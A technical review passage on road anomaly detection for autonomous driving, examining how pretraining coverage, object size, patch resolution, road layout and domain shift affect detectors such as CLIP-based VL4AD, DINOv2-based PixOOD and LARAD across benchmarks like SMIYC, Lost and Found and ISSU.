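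Animals make up a large part of the two sets collected from the web. Reichard and colleagues count 30 images of animals among the 60 in RoadAnomaly. Zhong and colleagues took 15 words from the file names of the SMIYC anomaly track, of which 11 are for animals, including "zebra", and four are for vehicles. Zebras are very unusual on European roads, but photographs of them are common online.

The anomaly track is likely to contain few objects that people rarely photograph, even though Chan and colleagues call the set of possible road anomalies boundless. They describe the track as a random sample of openly licensed web images that show a street scene with at least one anomaly in sufficient quality. Somebody therefore had to photograph each object, upload the picture and release it under an open licence. If the researchers searched by keyword, each object also needed a name they could search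 for.

The objects in the obstacle track were chosen from those available that could reasonably appear on a street, and the benchmark paper warns that the selection is highly biased towards Europe. The photographs were newly taken, but they show ordinary objects such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps.

The number of object types in Lost and Found depends on how one counts them. *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023), a survey, lists 42 individual object types in the dataset, which was recorded around Stuttgart. Chan and colleagues count only nine types in the test images and seven in the Fishyscapes validation images.

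The University of Bonn's *Panoptic Anomalies In Context (PANIC)* test set has a broader mix of objects. It contains 800 driving images, with 58 unknown categories and more than 4,000 objects. Its harder categories include electric scooters, recumbent bicycles and forklifts, which are less typical of these benchmarks than cows and boxes. All three still have established names and are easy to find in web photographs, so PANIC's wider range of objects doesn't necessarily include ones that are rare in web data.

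### Test images that may be in the pretraining data

A model may also have been pretrained on the test photographs themselves. Researchers collected the images in RoadAnomaly and the SMIYC anomaly track from the web, the latter between August 2019 and August 2021. Datasets such as LAION-400M also take their images from the web.

Researchers could check whether the benchmark images appear in some models' pretraining data. EPFL, the Swiss university that hosts RoadAnomaly, provides a file listing each image's author and source, and Chan and colleagues published a similar list for the anomaly track. Researchers could look up these sources in a public pretraining collection and then search for near-copies, since the same photograph often appears at several web addresses. VL4AD would be a good candidate because its encoder was pretrained on LAION-2B. This check is impossible for OpenAI's original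 CLIP because its training images are not public. Neither Zhong and colleagues nor Reichard and colleagues report such a check for their detectors.

If test images also appear in the web training data, their features could be more reliable than those of new photographs of the same objects. The training data would still not give a detector the outlines of the anomalies, because web captions do not include them.

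This is less of a concern for the obstacle track, since the researchers took those photographs themselves. *ObstacleTrack-images* (2021) made them available for download in April 2021, after OpenAI had released CLIP. Later web crawls could include them, but the images are in an archive file, which a crawler looking for captioned pictures would probably skip. UEM's AP of 94.4 on this track, with DINOv2 features, is therefore unlikely to depend on memorised test images. However, the objects themselves are common, so the score doesn't show that UEM can handle rare ones.

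### How accuracy depends on a concept's frequency

*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence on rare concepts. It compares how often a concept occurs in a model's pretraining data with how well the model handles it. The study covers 4,029 concepts from 27 test tasks, five pretraining collections and 34 models, ten of which are CLIP models. The largest collection has about 400 million image-text pairs.

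To count a concept such as "cow", they searched the captions for the word and used an image-tagging model, RAM++, to find pictures that show a cow. They counted an image-text pair only if both searches found it. Requiring both matters because captions often fail to match their pictures. The caption and picture had no concept in common in 5% of pairs in LAION-400M and 36% in YFCC-15M, a collection from the photo site Flickr.

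Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the frequency n:

accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀(n)

Here a and b are constants that depend on the model and the task. If a model recognises 40% of a concept's images after 1,000 training examples and 50% after 10,000, it would need 100,000 to reach 60%. Each further gain of 10 points requires ten times as many examples.

Common concepts are more likely to have near-copies of the test images in the training data, which could have produced this trend. To check, Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million pairs most similar to the test sets from a collection of 200 million. The trend remained, but accuracy dropped substantially, so near-copies probably raise scores, although some of the drop may come from training on a quarter less data.

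More than two thirds of the concepts were very rare relative to the size of the collections, but even a rare concept can have many examples. One that occurs in one of every 100,000 image-text pairs would still have about 4,000 examples in LAION-400M. Concepts that are rare in one collection also tend to be rare in the others, with correlations between concept frequencies of 0.63 to 0.97. Switching to another web collection may therefore not help much with an object that is rare online.

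Udandarao and colleagues then built a test set of 130,000 images, "Let It Wag!", from the 290 concepts that were least frequent across the collections, such as "wormsnake" and "tropical kingbird". The 40 CLIP models they tested were up to 20 points less accurate on it than on ImageNet, even though ImageNet has more classes to choose from. Among the larger models, each additional point of accuracy on ImageNet came with about 1.58 points on the rare concepts, so the gap narrowed as ImageNet accuracy rose. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, and the gap may well be smaller now.

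These results apply only partly to roads. A model has to distinguish a tropical kingbird from other birds to identify it correctly, but a road anomaly detector could mistake it for a sparrow without harm, as long as it did not assign it to one of the known classes. The trend is more relevant to systems such as Clipomaly that are designed to name the anomaly, and to VL4AD when a user adds a rare word to its query list. It is less informative about DINOv2, which does not learn from captions.

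An object can also be common in web images while the scene in which a benchmark shows it is rare. Tires are common, but most are probably attached to vehicles. A loose tire on asphalt may be much rarer, which could be one reason detectors have trouble with it. Udandarao and colleagues count a concept of several words by finding the captions that contain all of them, so a similar search for "tire" and "road" would give at least a rough estimate of how often such scenes appear.

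### Detectors on unusual domains

Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues (2025), in *Roboflow100-VL*, tested how well open-vocabulary detectors find objects that are unusual in web data. They started with a platform that hosts more than 500,000 public datasets, sorted the detection datasets by popularity and removed those with common classes. The benchmark has 100 datasets, 564 classes and 164,149 images.

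Grounding DINO, the text-guided detector that OoDDINO builds on, did best among the models tested with words alone. The table gives its average precision for boxes, first with only the class names and then after fine-tuning on ten examples per class:

| Domain | Names only | Ten examples per class |
|---|---|---|
| Plants and animals | 28.2 | 40.8 |
| Aerial images | 21.8 | 31.8 |
| Industrial | 10.3 | 37.5 |
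| Medical | 2.1 | 17.9 |
| All 100 datasets | 15.7 | 33.3 |

On ODinW-13, an older benchmark from the same platform with more common classes, Grounding DINO scored 49.2 when given only class names. The drop from that score is large, but rarity is only one possible cause. Robicheaux and colleagues deliberately included classes whose names give little information, such as the acronyms "DIP" and "MCP", or "block" and "set" as actions in volleyball. They also included X-rays and thermal images, which look quite different from ordinary photographs. They selected the datasets by judgement and did not count how often each class occurs in pretraining data.

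The second column suggests that poor names account for part of the problem. Ten examples per class raised the industrial score by 27 points, probably because the pretrained features already contained something useful about these objects. Fine-tuned Grounding DINO also beat all the smaller YOLO detectors trained on the same examples, whose best score was 23.4. Broad pretraining thus seems to help a model learn unusual objects even when it cannot find them by name. Written descriptions helped much less than examples. They raised the score of Qwen2.5-VL, a language model that accepts images, only from 5.4 to 7.4, and lowered the score of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

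None of the benchmark's seven categories covers driving. Road images are ordinary colour photographs, so the drop for a rare road object is probably smaller than for a medical scan. The few-shot results are of limited use for road anomalies, since nobody can collect ten examples of an object they have not anticipated. Plants and animals had the highest score with names only, which is relevant to roads. If the same holds there, a road benchmark with many animals will overstate how well such detectors handle other objects.

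### Common objects missed and rare objects found

How common an object is on the web does not reliably predict whether a detector will find it. VL4AD did badly on caravans and tires, which are common on the web but resemble known classes.

A detector may also find an object simply because it looks different from the road. Road inpainting, one of the 2021 baselines of Chan and colleagues, works this way. It erases one patch of the road at a time and redraws it from the surroundings, and a second network compares the result with the photograph. If a box covers the patch, the redrawn version shows plain road, and the network can detect the difference without being familiar with boxes.

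On the obstacle track, road inpainting missed 131 of the 388 obstacles and produced 586 false regions. The best baseline with outlier supervision missed 177 obstacles and produced 158 false regions. So a method that looks only for departures from plain road can find many unfamiliar objects, but it also flags many harmless patches. Familiarity with objects might help more with rejecting these patches than with finding the obstacles.

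Two properties of an object are therefore easy to confuse, namely how common it is on the web and how much it resembles a known class:

| | Unlike the known classes | Similar to a known class |
|---|---|---|
| Common on the web | Cow | Caravan |
| Rare or absent | Home-made farm machine | Camper built on an old fire engine |

Detectors should do worse on the bottom row if coverage in pretraining matters, and worse on the right if resemblance matters. The benchmark objects come mostly from the top row, where the difference between cows and caravans is already large, so they provide almost no evidence about the bottom row. A detector could find the farm machine easily and miss the camper, in which case rarity would have little to do with the error.

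### Unexpected hazards in dashcam videos

Dashcam recordings avoid some of the selection in the older sets because the camera is already running when something unexpected happens. *COOOL* (2024) contains 200 dashcam videos whose hazards include kangaroos, wild boars, plastic bags and smoke, as well as ordinary cars and pedestrians. The videos come from different parts of the world and vary in quality, according to *Zero-shot Hazard Identification in Autonomous Driving* (2024). The accompanying competition has a separate task for naming the hazard.

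Greer, Keskar and colleagues (2026), in *Vision and Language*, tested CLIP on about 200 of these videos and added normal driving footage so that about half of the frames showed no hazard. They compared each frame with two phrases, one for a type of hazard and one for normal driving. They used the difference between the two similarities as the hazard score and flagged a frame if its score exceeded a threshold tuned for that type of hazard.

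They measured how well the flagged periods matched the true ones by dividing the time in both by the time in either. If a hazard lasts four seconds and the system flags four seconds, of which only two are correct, the overlap is 2/6 = 0.33. The second column below applies the same measure to periods without a hazard:

| Type of hazard | Overlap, hazard | Overlap, no hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Low visibility | 0.667 | 0.988 |
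| Animal | 0.532 | 0.874 |
| Construction zone | 0.381 | 0.989 |
| Pedestrian | 0.370 | 0.828 |
| Airborne or falling object | 0.256 | 0.951 |
| Road debris | 0.230 | 0.898 |
| Emergency scene | 0.037 | 0.949 |

Greer and colleagues suggest that CLIP did well on animals because its training data include many of them. That is plausible, but frequency cannot explain the whole ranking. People are surely at least as common in web images as deer and kangaroos, yet pedestrians scored lower. A pedestrian is a hazard in the road but not on the sidewalk, and a comparison with single words or phrases may not capture that difference. Emergency vehicles are also common online, and Greer and colleagues attribute their low score to flashing lights, which are hard to recognise in a single frame. For debris, they suspect that small objects disappear when the system shrinks the image for CLIP.

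The wording also had a large effect. For construction zones, the phrases "road work ahead" and "a road with nothing unusual" gave a combined score of 0.56. With "construction zone" and "a clear lane with no hazard", the score fell to 0.31. The videos and the pretraining data were the same in both cases, so a low score for one type of hazard is weak evidence that the type is rare in that data.

Greer and colleagues also combined the seven types into one alarm. When any type could trigger it, the alarm went off in 96% of the hazard videos but also in 66% of the normal ones. Requiring a general hazard phrase to match as well lowered these figures to 92% and 30%. CLIP therefore responds to many unexpected events, but with frequent false alarms, and it does not locate the hazard in the image.

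The successor challenge, described in *2COOOL* (AlShami, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2025), moves further from anomaly segmentation. Systems search driving data for hazards and accidents, then write incident reports. A good report requires the system to understand and describe what happened, so a low score would not show whether the system had failed to detect an unfamiliar object.

### A test that could settle the question

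A decisive test would compare rare and common objects that are otherwise alike. It should start with a model whose pretraining data are searchable, such as VL4AD with LAION-2B. Researchers could count each type of object with the method of Udandarao and colleagues, then group the types by frequency. For DINOv2, a count based on images alone would be more suitable, but it would require access to the model's training images.

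The rarest objects are difficult to count because a tagging model can count only what it recognises. Researchers could build some objects specially for the test, so that no photographs of them can exist online. They could also search the pretraining images for the closest visual matches, in case something very similar exists.

The objects should then be placed on the same roads at the same distances, as Chan and colleagues did for the obstacle track. Each rare object should be paired with a common one of about the same size and contrast with the road. The two should also resemble the known classes equally closely, because a comparison of cows with home-built campers could not separate the effect of rarity from that of resembling a truck.

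Detection and naming should be scored separately because one can improve while the other gets worse, and detection matters more for safety. When Reichard and colleagues replaced Clipomaly's WordNet dictionary with one from another method, CaSED, the similarity of its names to the correct labels rose from 0.44 to 0.50, but its detection AP on RoadAnomaly fell from 76.5 to 71.3.

Finally, the test should include a detector with narrower pretraining but otherwise the same design. Rare objects might be harder for any detector, so a drop on them would not by itself show that web coverage matters. These invented figures give the share of objects found at the same false alarm rate:

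| Detector | Common objects | Rare objects, case A | Rare objects, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad pretraining | 90% | 70% | 75% |
| Narrow pretraining | 75% | 70% | 60% |

In both cases, broad pretraining gives a 15-point advantage on common objects. In case A, the advantage disappears on rare objects, which would support the view that pretraining only moves the problem to objects outside its coverage. In case B, the advantage remains 15 points, so the features would be useful beyond the objects the model was pretrained on. Testing only the broad detector could not distinguish the two cases, because it would show a drop in both.

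By a standard calculation, the test would need about 200 independent objects per group to reliably detect a difference between 90% and 80% of objects found. The obstacle track has 388 obstacles but only 31 types, and several photographs of the same toy provide less evidence than photographs of different objects. PANIC has more types and many more objects, so it may be a better starting point for the common group.

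Existing studies cover parts of this test. Udandarao and colleagues counted concepts, but they tested recognition and image generation rather than road anomaly detection. Zhong and colleagues compared types of road object, but did not count how often each type appears or match the objects for size. Reichard and colleagues scored detection and naming separately, but did not group the objects by frequency. A simple first step would be to count the 26 types of object on the SMIYC anomaly track in LAION-2B and compare the counts with the detectors' scores for each type. Because the labels are hidden, the benchmark's organisers would have to compute those scores.

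## Small obstacles, road context and changed conditions

Many of the remaining failures may come from an object's size, its surroundings or scene conditions rather than gaps in pretraining.

### A closer view of the same obstacle

The objects on the SMIYC obstacle track are mostly familiar things, such as stuffed toys and tree stumps. VL4AD has an encoder pretrained on two billion image-text pairs, yet it did much worse on this track than UNO, a vision-only detector. The table shows both without real outlier images. "Overlap" measures how well the predictions cover the true obstacles, and "precision" is the average share of a predicted region that lies on one:

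| Detector | AP | FPR95 | Overlap | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL4AD | 76.4 | 0.6 | 42.5 | 19.0 |
| VL4AD, with names of anomalies | 78.7 | 0.6 | 36.4 | 22.4 |
| UNO | 89.0 | 0.6 | 66.9 | 74.9 |

The added names are animals and vehicles from the anomaly track, so the second row doesn't show whether words such as "tree stump" would have helped.

UNO and VL4AD have the same FPR95 on this track, so they do equally well when they have to catch 95% of the obstacle pixels, each with a pixel precision of about 33%. At stricter thresholds, UNO produces far fewer false positives, while VL4AD still flags a good deal of ordinary road.

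To find the cause, Zhong and colleagues examined the validation images, where VL4AD scored obstacles only a little higher than the surrounding road, especially at a distance. When they gave the network only a crop around an obstacle, the obstacle stood out far more clearly, with few extra false alarms. The network, its vocabulary and its pretraining were unchanged, so a lack of knowledge about the object cannot explain the weak response to the full image.

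This test consists of a few example images without scores, and Zhong and colleagues used the true labels to place the crops. Cropping didn't help every detector. RbA already separated obstacles from the road in the full images and produced more false positives on the crops.

Zhong and colleagues suspect the encoder's pretraining is responsible, because it used pictures with the main object in the center. A caption seldom mentions a box that fills 0.1% of a photograph, so pretraining does little to teach the encoder to represent it. They suggest training with rescaled images or using features from earlier layers. Both remedies would change how the network handles scale but not which objects it has been trained on.

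### What fits into a patch

Small obstacles can also get lost when the encoder divides up the image. DINOv2 turns each patch of 14 by 14 pixels into one vector, and DINOv3 does the same with patches of 16 by 16. Suppose an obstacle is 20 pixels wide and 20 pixels high. How much of a patch it fills depends on where it happens to lie on the grid:

| | 14-pixel patches | 16-pixel patches |
|---|---|---|
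| Area of the obstacle, in patches | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Positions in which it fills at least one whole patch | 25% | 10% |
| Share of the fullest patch in the worst position | 51% | 39% |

In most positions, every vector that covers part of the obstacle also covers some road. Shrinking the image from 2,048 to 640 pixels wide to save time makes the problem worse, because the obstacle is then only about 6 pixels wide. It fills at most 20% of a 14-pixel patch or 15% of a 16-pixel patch, so the vector mostly represents asphalt.

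This is not an absolute limit, since a few unusual pixels can still change a patch's vector, and the network also compares neighbouring patches. The average obstacle on the SMIYC track is also larger than in this example, at roughly 46 by 46 pixels. UEM reached an AP of 94.4 there with DINOv2's 14-pixel patches, so these patches are evidently small enough for most of the obstacles. VL4AD's convolutional encoder doesn't use such patches, but its last stage also produces only one vector for every 32 by 32 pixels.

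*AD4AD* (2026), which tests general anomaly detectors on driving scenes, reports that they tend to miss distant or tiny objects and attributes this to coarse patch features. But the ISSU dataset shows that detectors without web-scale pretraining have trouble with small objects too. Laskar, Vojíř and colleagues (2025) introduced ISSU in *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns*. It contains Indian street scenes, including 980 still test images and 1,140 labelled frames from dashcam videos. The anomalies are on the road or within about two meters of it, and include tires, barricades, deep potholes and street vendors' goods.

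The supplement to *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* gives object-level F1 by size for the still images. The sizes are the sides of a square with the same area, in pixels. PixOOD uses DINOv2, while RbA and UNO are vision-only detectors trained with outlier images:

| Size of anomaly | PixOOD | RbA | UNO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 16 | 22.4 | 11.9 | 28.5 |
| 16 to 48 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 51.1 |
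| 48 to 112 | 51.2 | 71.4 | 77.8 |
| Over 112 | 20.3 | 69.9 | 68.3 |

These scores evidently leave out most false alarms, because PixOOD's overall F1 on the same images was only 1.9. They still show that RbA and UNO do worst on the smallest objects. PixOOD does better than RbA on those but very badly on the largest objects, which it seldom marks completely.

### DINOv2 and DINOv3 at different resolutions

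PixOOD did better with DINOv2 than with DINOv3 when de Martino and colleagues tested it with the small versions of both backbones on 1,203 frames of Lost and Found. Counting only the road region, DINOv2 had an AP of 87.46 and an FPR95 of 1.81, while DINOv3 had 78.86 and 14.61. If coverage were what mattered, DINOv3 should have done better, because it is newer and was pretrained on far more images. De Martino and colleagues consider its larger patches the likely cause of the weaker results. A 2,048 by 1,024 pixel frame contains 10,658 of DINOv2's patches but only 8,192 of DINOv3's.

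They also trained both versions on railway scenes and tested them on photographs with virtual obstacles added. The AP depended strongly on the size of the input:

| Image width in pixels | DINOv2 | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,792 | 43.6 | 56.8 |
| 896 | 46.8 | 24.9 |
| 640 | 39.5 | 10.6 |

DINOv3 was better than DINOv2 at the largest image size and far worse at the other two. Resolution clearly matters, but the number of patches can't fully explain the difference. DINOv2 reached an AP of 39.5 on images 640 pixels wide, or 45 patches across, while DINOv3 reached only 24.9 on images 896 pixels wide, or 56 patches across.

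*Flownomaly* (2026) reports a similar result in industrial inspection, where DINOv3 did no better than DINOv2 even when its input was enlarged so that both backbones produced a grid of 48 by 48 patches. A similar check on Lost and Found would be easy, since enlarging the frames to 2,336 by 1,168 pixels would give DINOv3 as many patches as DINOv2.

### The road and the whole image

The small DINOv2 version's AP of 87.46 covers only pixels in the road region. When de Martino and colleagues evaluated the full frame, its AP fell to 0.20 and its FPR95 rose to 70.49, while DINOv3 had an AP of 0.31 and an FPR95 of 62.11. The scores on the road were the same in both tests, so the decline comes entirely from false alarms elsewhere, such as on buildings, vegetation and sky.

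The fall is steep because obstacles are tiny compared with everything around the road. If an obstacle covers 2,000 pixels and the detector gives higher scores to 100,000 pixels of facades and trees, precision cannot exceed 2%, even if the detector separates the obstacle perfectly from the asphalt.

Part of the decline may come from the labels. The original Lost and Found labels mark only the obstacles and a coarse road area, so if everything else counts as normal, detecting a dumpster beside the road counts as a false alarm. The car's own hood could cause more false alarms, because Cityscapes labels it void and a detector trained on that dataset never learns it as a known object.

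ISSU avoids much of this problem because its labels include the 19 Cityscapes classes as well as the anomalies. The large version of PixOOD, trained on ISSU's own street scenes, had an AP of 93.1 and an FPR95 of 4.3 when only road and anomaly pixels counted, but an AP of 20.3 and an FPR95 of 39.4 over all labelled pixels. The decline is less extreme than on Lost and Found but still very large.

RbA, trained with outlier images, lost much less, with AP falling from 95.8 to 79.1 and FPR95 rising from 1.7 to 3.9. Laskar and colleagues explain that pixel-level methods do not group pixels into objects and so flag many scattered pixels. RbA can assign a whole facade to one "building" mask, so an odd window inside it has little effect, whereas PixOOD judges every patch separately. Buildings and trees are known classes and very common in web images, so gaps in pretraining coverage are unlikely to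 have caused these false alarms.

The choice of which pixels to score may also explain why PixOOD's published AP on RoadAnomaly is 96.4 in some comparisons but 66.4 in the tests of Delić and colleagues. Laskar and colleagues, who include PixOOD's developers, list RoadAnomaly with 9.85% anomalous and 33.16% normal pixels, so on average more than half of each image would be excluded from scoring. If the 96.4 comes from this version, it mainly measures performance on and near the road and is weaker evidence that DINOv2's features separate unknown objects from a whole street scene.

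### Adding the layout of the road

Context matters even when only the road counts, because a traffic cone is harmless at the roadside but dangerous in the lane, although it looks the same in both places. *LARAD* describes a method that learns this difference from training images in which background objects from Cityscapes have been moved onto the road. These objects were captured with the same camera as the rest of the scene and have similar textures, so the detector can't recognise them just by their unfamiliar look, as it might with objects pasted in from COCO. More than 6,000 images remained after people removed implausible ones, such as those with floating objects.

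LARAD starts with a segmentation network that uses DINOv2 and keeps its weights frozen. An added branch exchanges information between neighbouring patches, then concentrates on those where the network is less than about 90% sure of a known class. The results, as AP and FPR95, are strong except on Lost and Found:

| Test set | LARAD | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| SMIYC anomaly track | 96.6 / 2.5 | UNO: 96.3 / 2.0 |
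| SMIYC obstacle track | 90.6 / 0.1 | UNO: 93.2 / 0.2 |
| RoadAnomaly | 94.1 / 4.0 | UNO: 88.5 / 7.4 |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 77.8 / 11.6 | PixOOD: 93.6 / 0.5 |

The PixOOD figures for Lost and Found may again cover only the road area, since Delić and colleagues measured an AP of 40.6. But LARAD's FPR95 of 11.6 is poor for this dataset. *LARAD* attributes this to the method's reliance on layout, which makes it less sensitive to very small, isolated obstacles. Resolution could be another cause, because LARAD resizes its input to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. This halves the width of a Lost and Found frame, so an obstacle 20 pixels wide shrinks to 10.

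It is hard to say how much of the success comes from layout. On RoadAnomaly, adding the images with moved objects raised AP from 92.1 to 94.1, and removing the exchange between neighbouring patches lowered it to 92.3. Both effects are modest, and the first may partly reflect the extra training data. *LARAD* gives no separate scores for tires or cones, for which layout should matter most. It also shows an example where the method wrongly flags distant mountains because neither their texture nor their place in the scene had appeared in training.

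Other methods supply the layout without training. Yan and Elger look for holes in the outline of the road. Varghese, Hueger and Maag (2026), in *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation*, prompt SAM 2 to segment the road itself. They place three points low in the image, where the road normally is, and two negative points higher up, where there are usually buildings or sky. SAM 2 gives each pixel a value ℓ, which is high where it is confident that the pixel belongs to the road. The anomaly score is:

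s = 1 − σ(ℓ)

Here σ is the sigmoid function. A road pixel with ℓ = 5 gets a score below 0.01, and a pixel with ℓ = −3 on a box gets about 0.95.

This score is also high for some manhole covers and lane markings. To filter these out, a second model estimates the depth of every pixel from the single image, and the system discards a region if its depth is close to that of the surrounding road. The check relies on obstacles sticking up from the road, which they do even if the training images contain nothing like them.

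The check could fail for a flat sheet of metal, and perhaps for a small, distant box whose estimated depth is close to the road's. Varghese and colleagues report strong results on road-centered benchmarks, but warn that a nearby obstacle can lie under one of the points meant to mark the road. SAM 2 might then include the obstacle in its road mask.

### Night, rain and unfamiliar streets

A model that has learned an object's name can still fail to recognise the object in an unfamiliar kind of scene. Zhao and colleagues tested this with a benchmark of driving images covering bad weather, night, different regions and construction sites. CAT-Seg's mean overlap on 19 driving classes rose from 31.6% to 49.3% when it was trained on about 3,000 Cityscapes images with seven labelled classes instead of 118,000 general images with 171.

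Those seven classes were road, sidewalk, building, vegetation, sky, person and car, so CAT-Seg had no Cityscapes labels for trucks, bicycles or traffic signs. It still did better overall. On test sets with up to 41 classes each, including animals and construction equipment, the average rose from 32.4% to 50.0%. Even training on 25,000 video game frames with the same seven classes gave 47.5% on the 19-class test. CLIP apparently already encoded information about the other classes, and training on street scenes made it usable.

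To find the cause, Zhao and colleagues mapped the similarity between each image region and a word. In an ordinary scene, similarity to "sky" is high over the sky. As scenes became less familiar, the maps became patchier and extended into unrelated regions. CAT-Seg then combines information from different positions, which can spread these errors.

Their own method, S²-Corr, instead moves through the image row by row and keeps a running memory h:

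h_t = A_t · h_(t−1) + B_t · x_t

Here x_t describes the similarities at position t, A_t controls how much of the memory remains, and B_t controls how much new information enters. If A_t is 0.8 at every step, information from ten steps back has a weight of 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, so distant errors fade. S²-Corr raised the overlap from 49.3% to 55.8% on the 19 classes and from 50.0% to 53.2% on the larger sets.

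Zhao and colleagues also tried S²-Corr on anomaly benchmarks. They added 150 general names from COCO-Stuff to the 19 Cityscapes classes and treated every pixel with one of the added names as anomalous. The table compares its overlap with the true anomalies, in percent, with that of S2M, which uses SAM and trains on pasted objects:

| Test set | S2M | S²-Corr |
|---|---|---|
| SMIYC anomaly track | 77.5 | 82.9 |
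| SMIYC obstacle track | 67.6 | 76.2 |
| RoadAnomaly | 58.5 | 66.5 |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 30.5 | 36.3 |

The obstacle-track result suggests that VL4AD's weakness there is not inherent in image-text models. However, the S2M figures for the two SMIYC tracks come from validation sets of only 10 and 30 images, and S²-Corr's probably do too. Zhao and colleagues did not report AP or FPR95, so the results can't be compared directly with VL4AD's or UNO's.

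ISSU shows the effect of unfamiliar streets on anomaly detectors more directly. Laskar and colleagues trained each detector once on Indian scenes and once on Cityscapes, then tested both versions on the same Indian images. RbA and UNO also used outlier images. The figures are AP and FPR95:

| Detector | Training scenes | All labelled pixels | Road and anomalies only |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixOOD | ISSU | 20.3 / 39.4 | 93.1 / 4.3 |
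| PixOOD | Cityscapes | 11.4 / 73.7 | 92.3 / 5.1 |
| RbA | ISSU | 79.1 / 3.9 | 95.8 / 1.7 |
| RbA | Cityscapes | 56.4 / 80.7 | 76.1 / 68.9 |
| UNO | ISSU | 71.4 / 3.0 | 94.0 / 1.2 |
| UNO | Cityscapes | 55.5 / 92.9 | 66.3 / 90.8 |

On the road, PixOOD did almost as well after training on Cityscapes, which shows mostly German streets, as after training on Indian streets. This is good evidence for frozen DINOv2 features. Laskar and colleagues point out that roads look similar in different countries, but RbA and UNO did far worse on the same roads. When trained on Cityscapes, they found about 79% of the anomalous pixels in the whole scene with 5% of normal pixels wrongly flagged. They scored many of the remaining anomalous pixels so low that reaching 95% recall meant flagging most of the image.

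Poor light had a similar effect. In night, fog, rain and dawn scenes, the AP of the ISSU version of RbA was only slightly lower than by day (75.4 against 79.6), but its FPR95 rose from 3.4 to 74.4. PixOOD's AP over all labelled pixels fell from 34.2 to 5.6. Only 132 of the still images show such conditions, so a few difficult objects could strongly affect these figures.

### Larger inputs, crops and driving data

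More driving data is a better-supported solution to these problems than larger inputs or crops. Training on ISSU cut RbA's FPR95 from 80.7 to 3.9 over all labelled pixels. But on dashcam videos, also from Indian roads but recorded with a cheaper type of camera, the same version had an FPR95 of 29.4, and its AP fell from 79.1 to 37.7. Developers would therefore need data from the cameras they use as well as from the relevant roads. Training on ISSU also cut PixOOD's FPR95 over all labelled pixels from 73.7 to 39.4, but PixOOD still produced many false alarms beside the road.

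Larger inputs cost time. de Martino and colleagues measured PixOOD on a Jetson AGX Orin, a computer for use on board vehicles, and aimed for 25 frames per second. They moved the scoring from the main processor to the graphics processor, replaced its formulas with a precomputed table and compiled the network for the hardware:

| Small backbone | 640 pixels wide | 896 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, original code | 4.2 frames/s | 2.2 frames/s |
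| DINOv2, optimised | 75.1 frames/s | 35.5 frames/s |
| DINOv3, optimised | 46.0 frames/s | 19.7 frames/s |

DINOv3 is slower here because it became unstable with the 16-bit numbers that DINOv2 uses, so it had to run with 32-bit numbers.

The AP of 87.46 on Lost and Found comes from frames 2,048 pixels wide, and de Martino and colleagues give no speed for that size. These frames have about four times as many pixels as the 896-pixel input, so DINOv2 would process fewer than 9 per second if the time grows at least in proportion. That rate misses the target but might still be useful, since a car at 50 km/h travels about 1.6 meters in the time needed for one frame. LARAD reached 13.8 frames per second, but on a desktop graphics card, and its developers have not yet adapted it to the Jetson.

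A larger input does not always improve accuracy. On the railway images, DINOv2 had a slightly higher AP at 896 pixels than at 1,792. Zhao and colleagues found that their image-text models worked best when trained on images about the size used in pretraining, around 448 pixels, and did much worse with far larger or smaller ones.

Cropping could save some of this processing time. A system could run the detector once on the whole frame, shrunk to 640 pixels, and once on a 640-pixel-wide section of the original frame around the distant road. The 20-pixel obstacle would keep its full size in the second image. At the measured speed, the two passes would take about 27 milliseconds, or 37 frames per second. But the crop has to cover the distant road, which is not always in the middle of the frame on a curve or a hill. A tight crop also removes the surroundings that show whether a tire is lying in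 the lane or belongs to a parked car.
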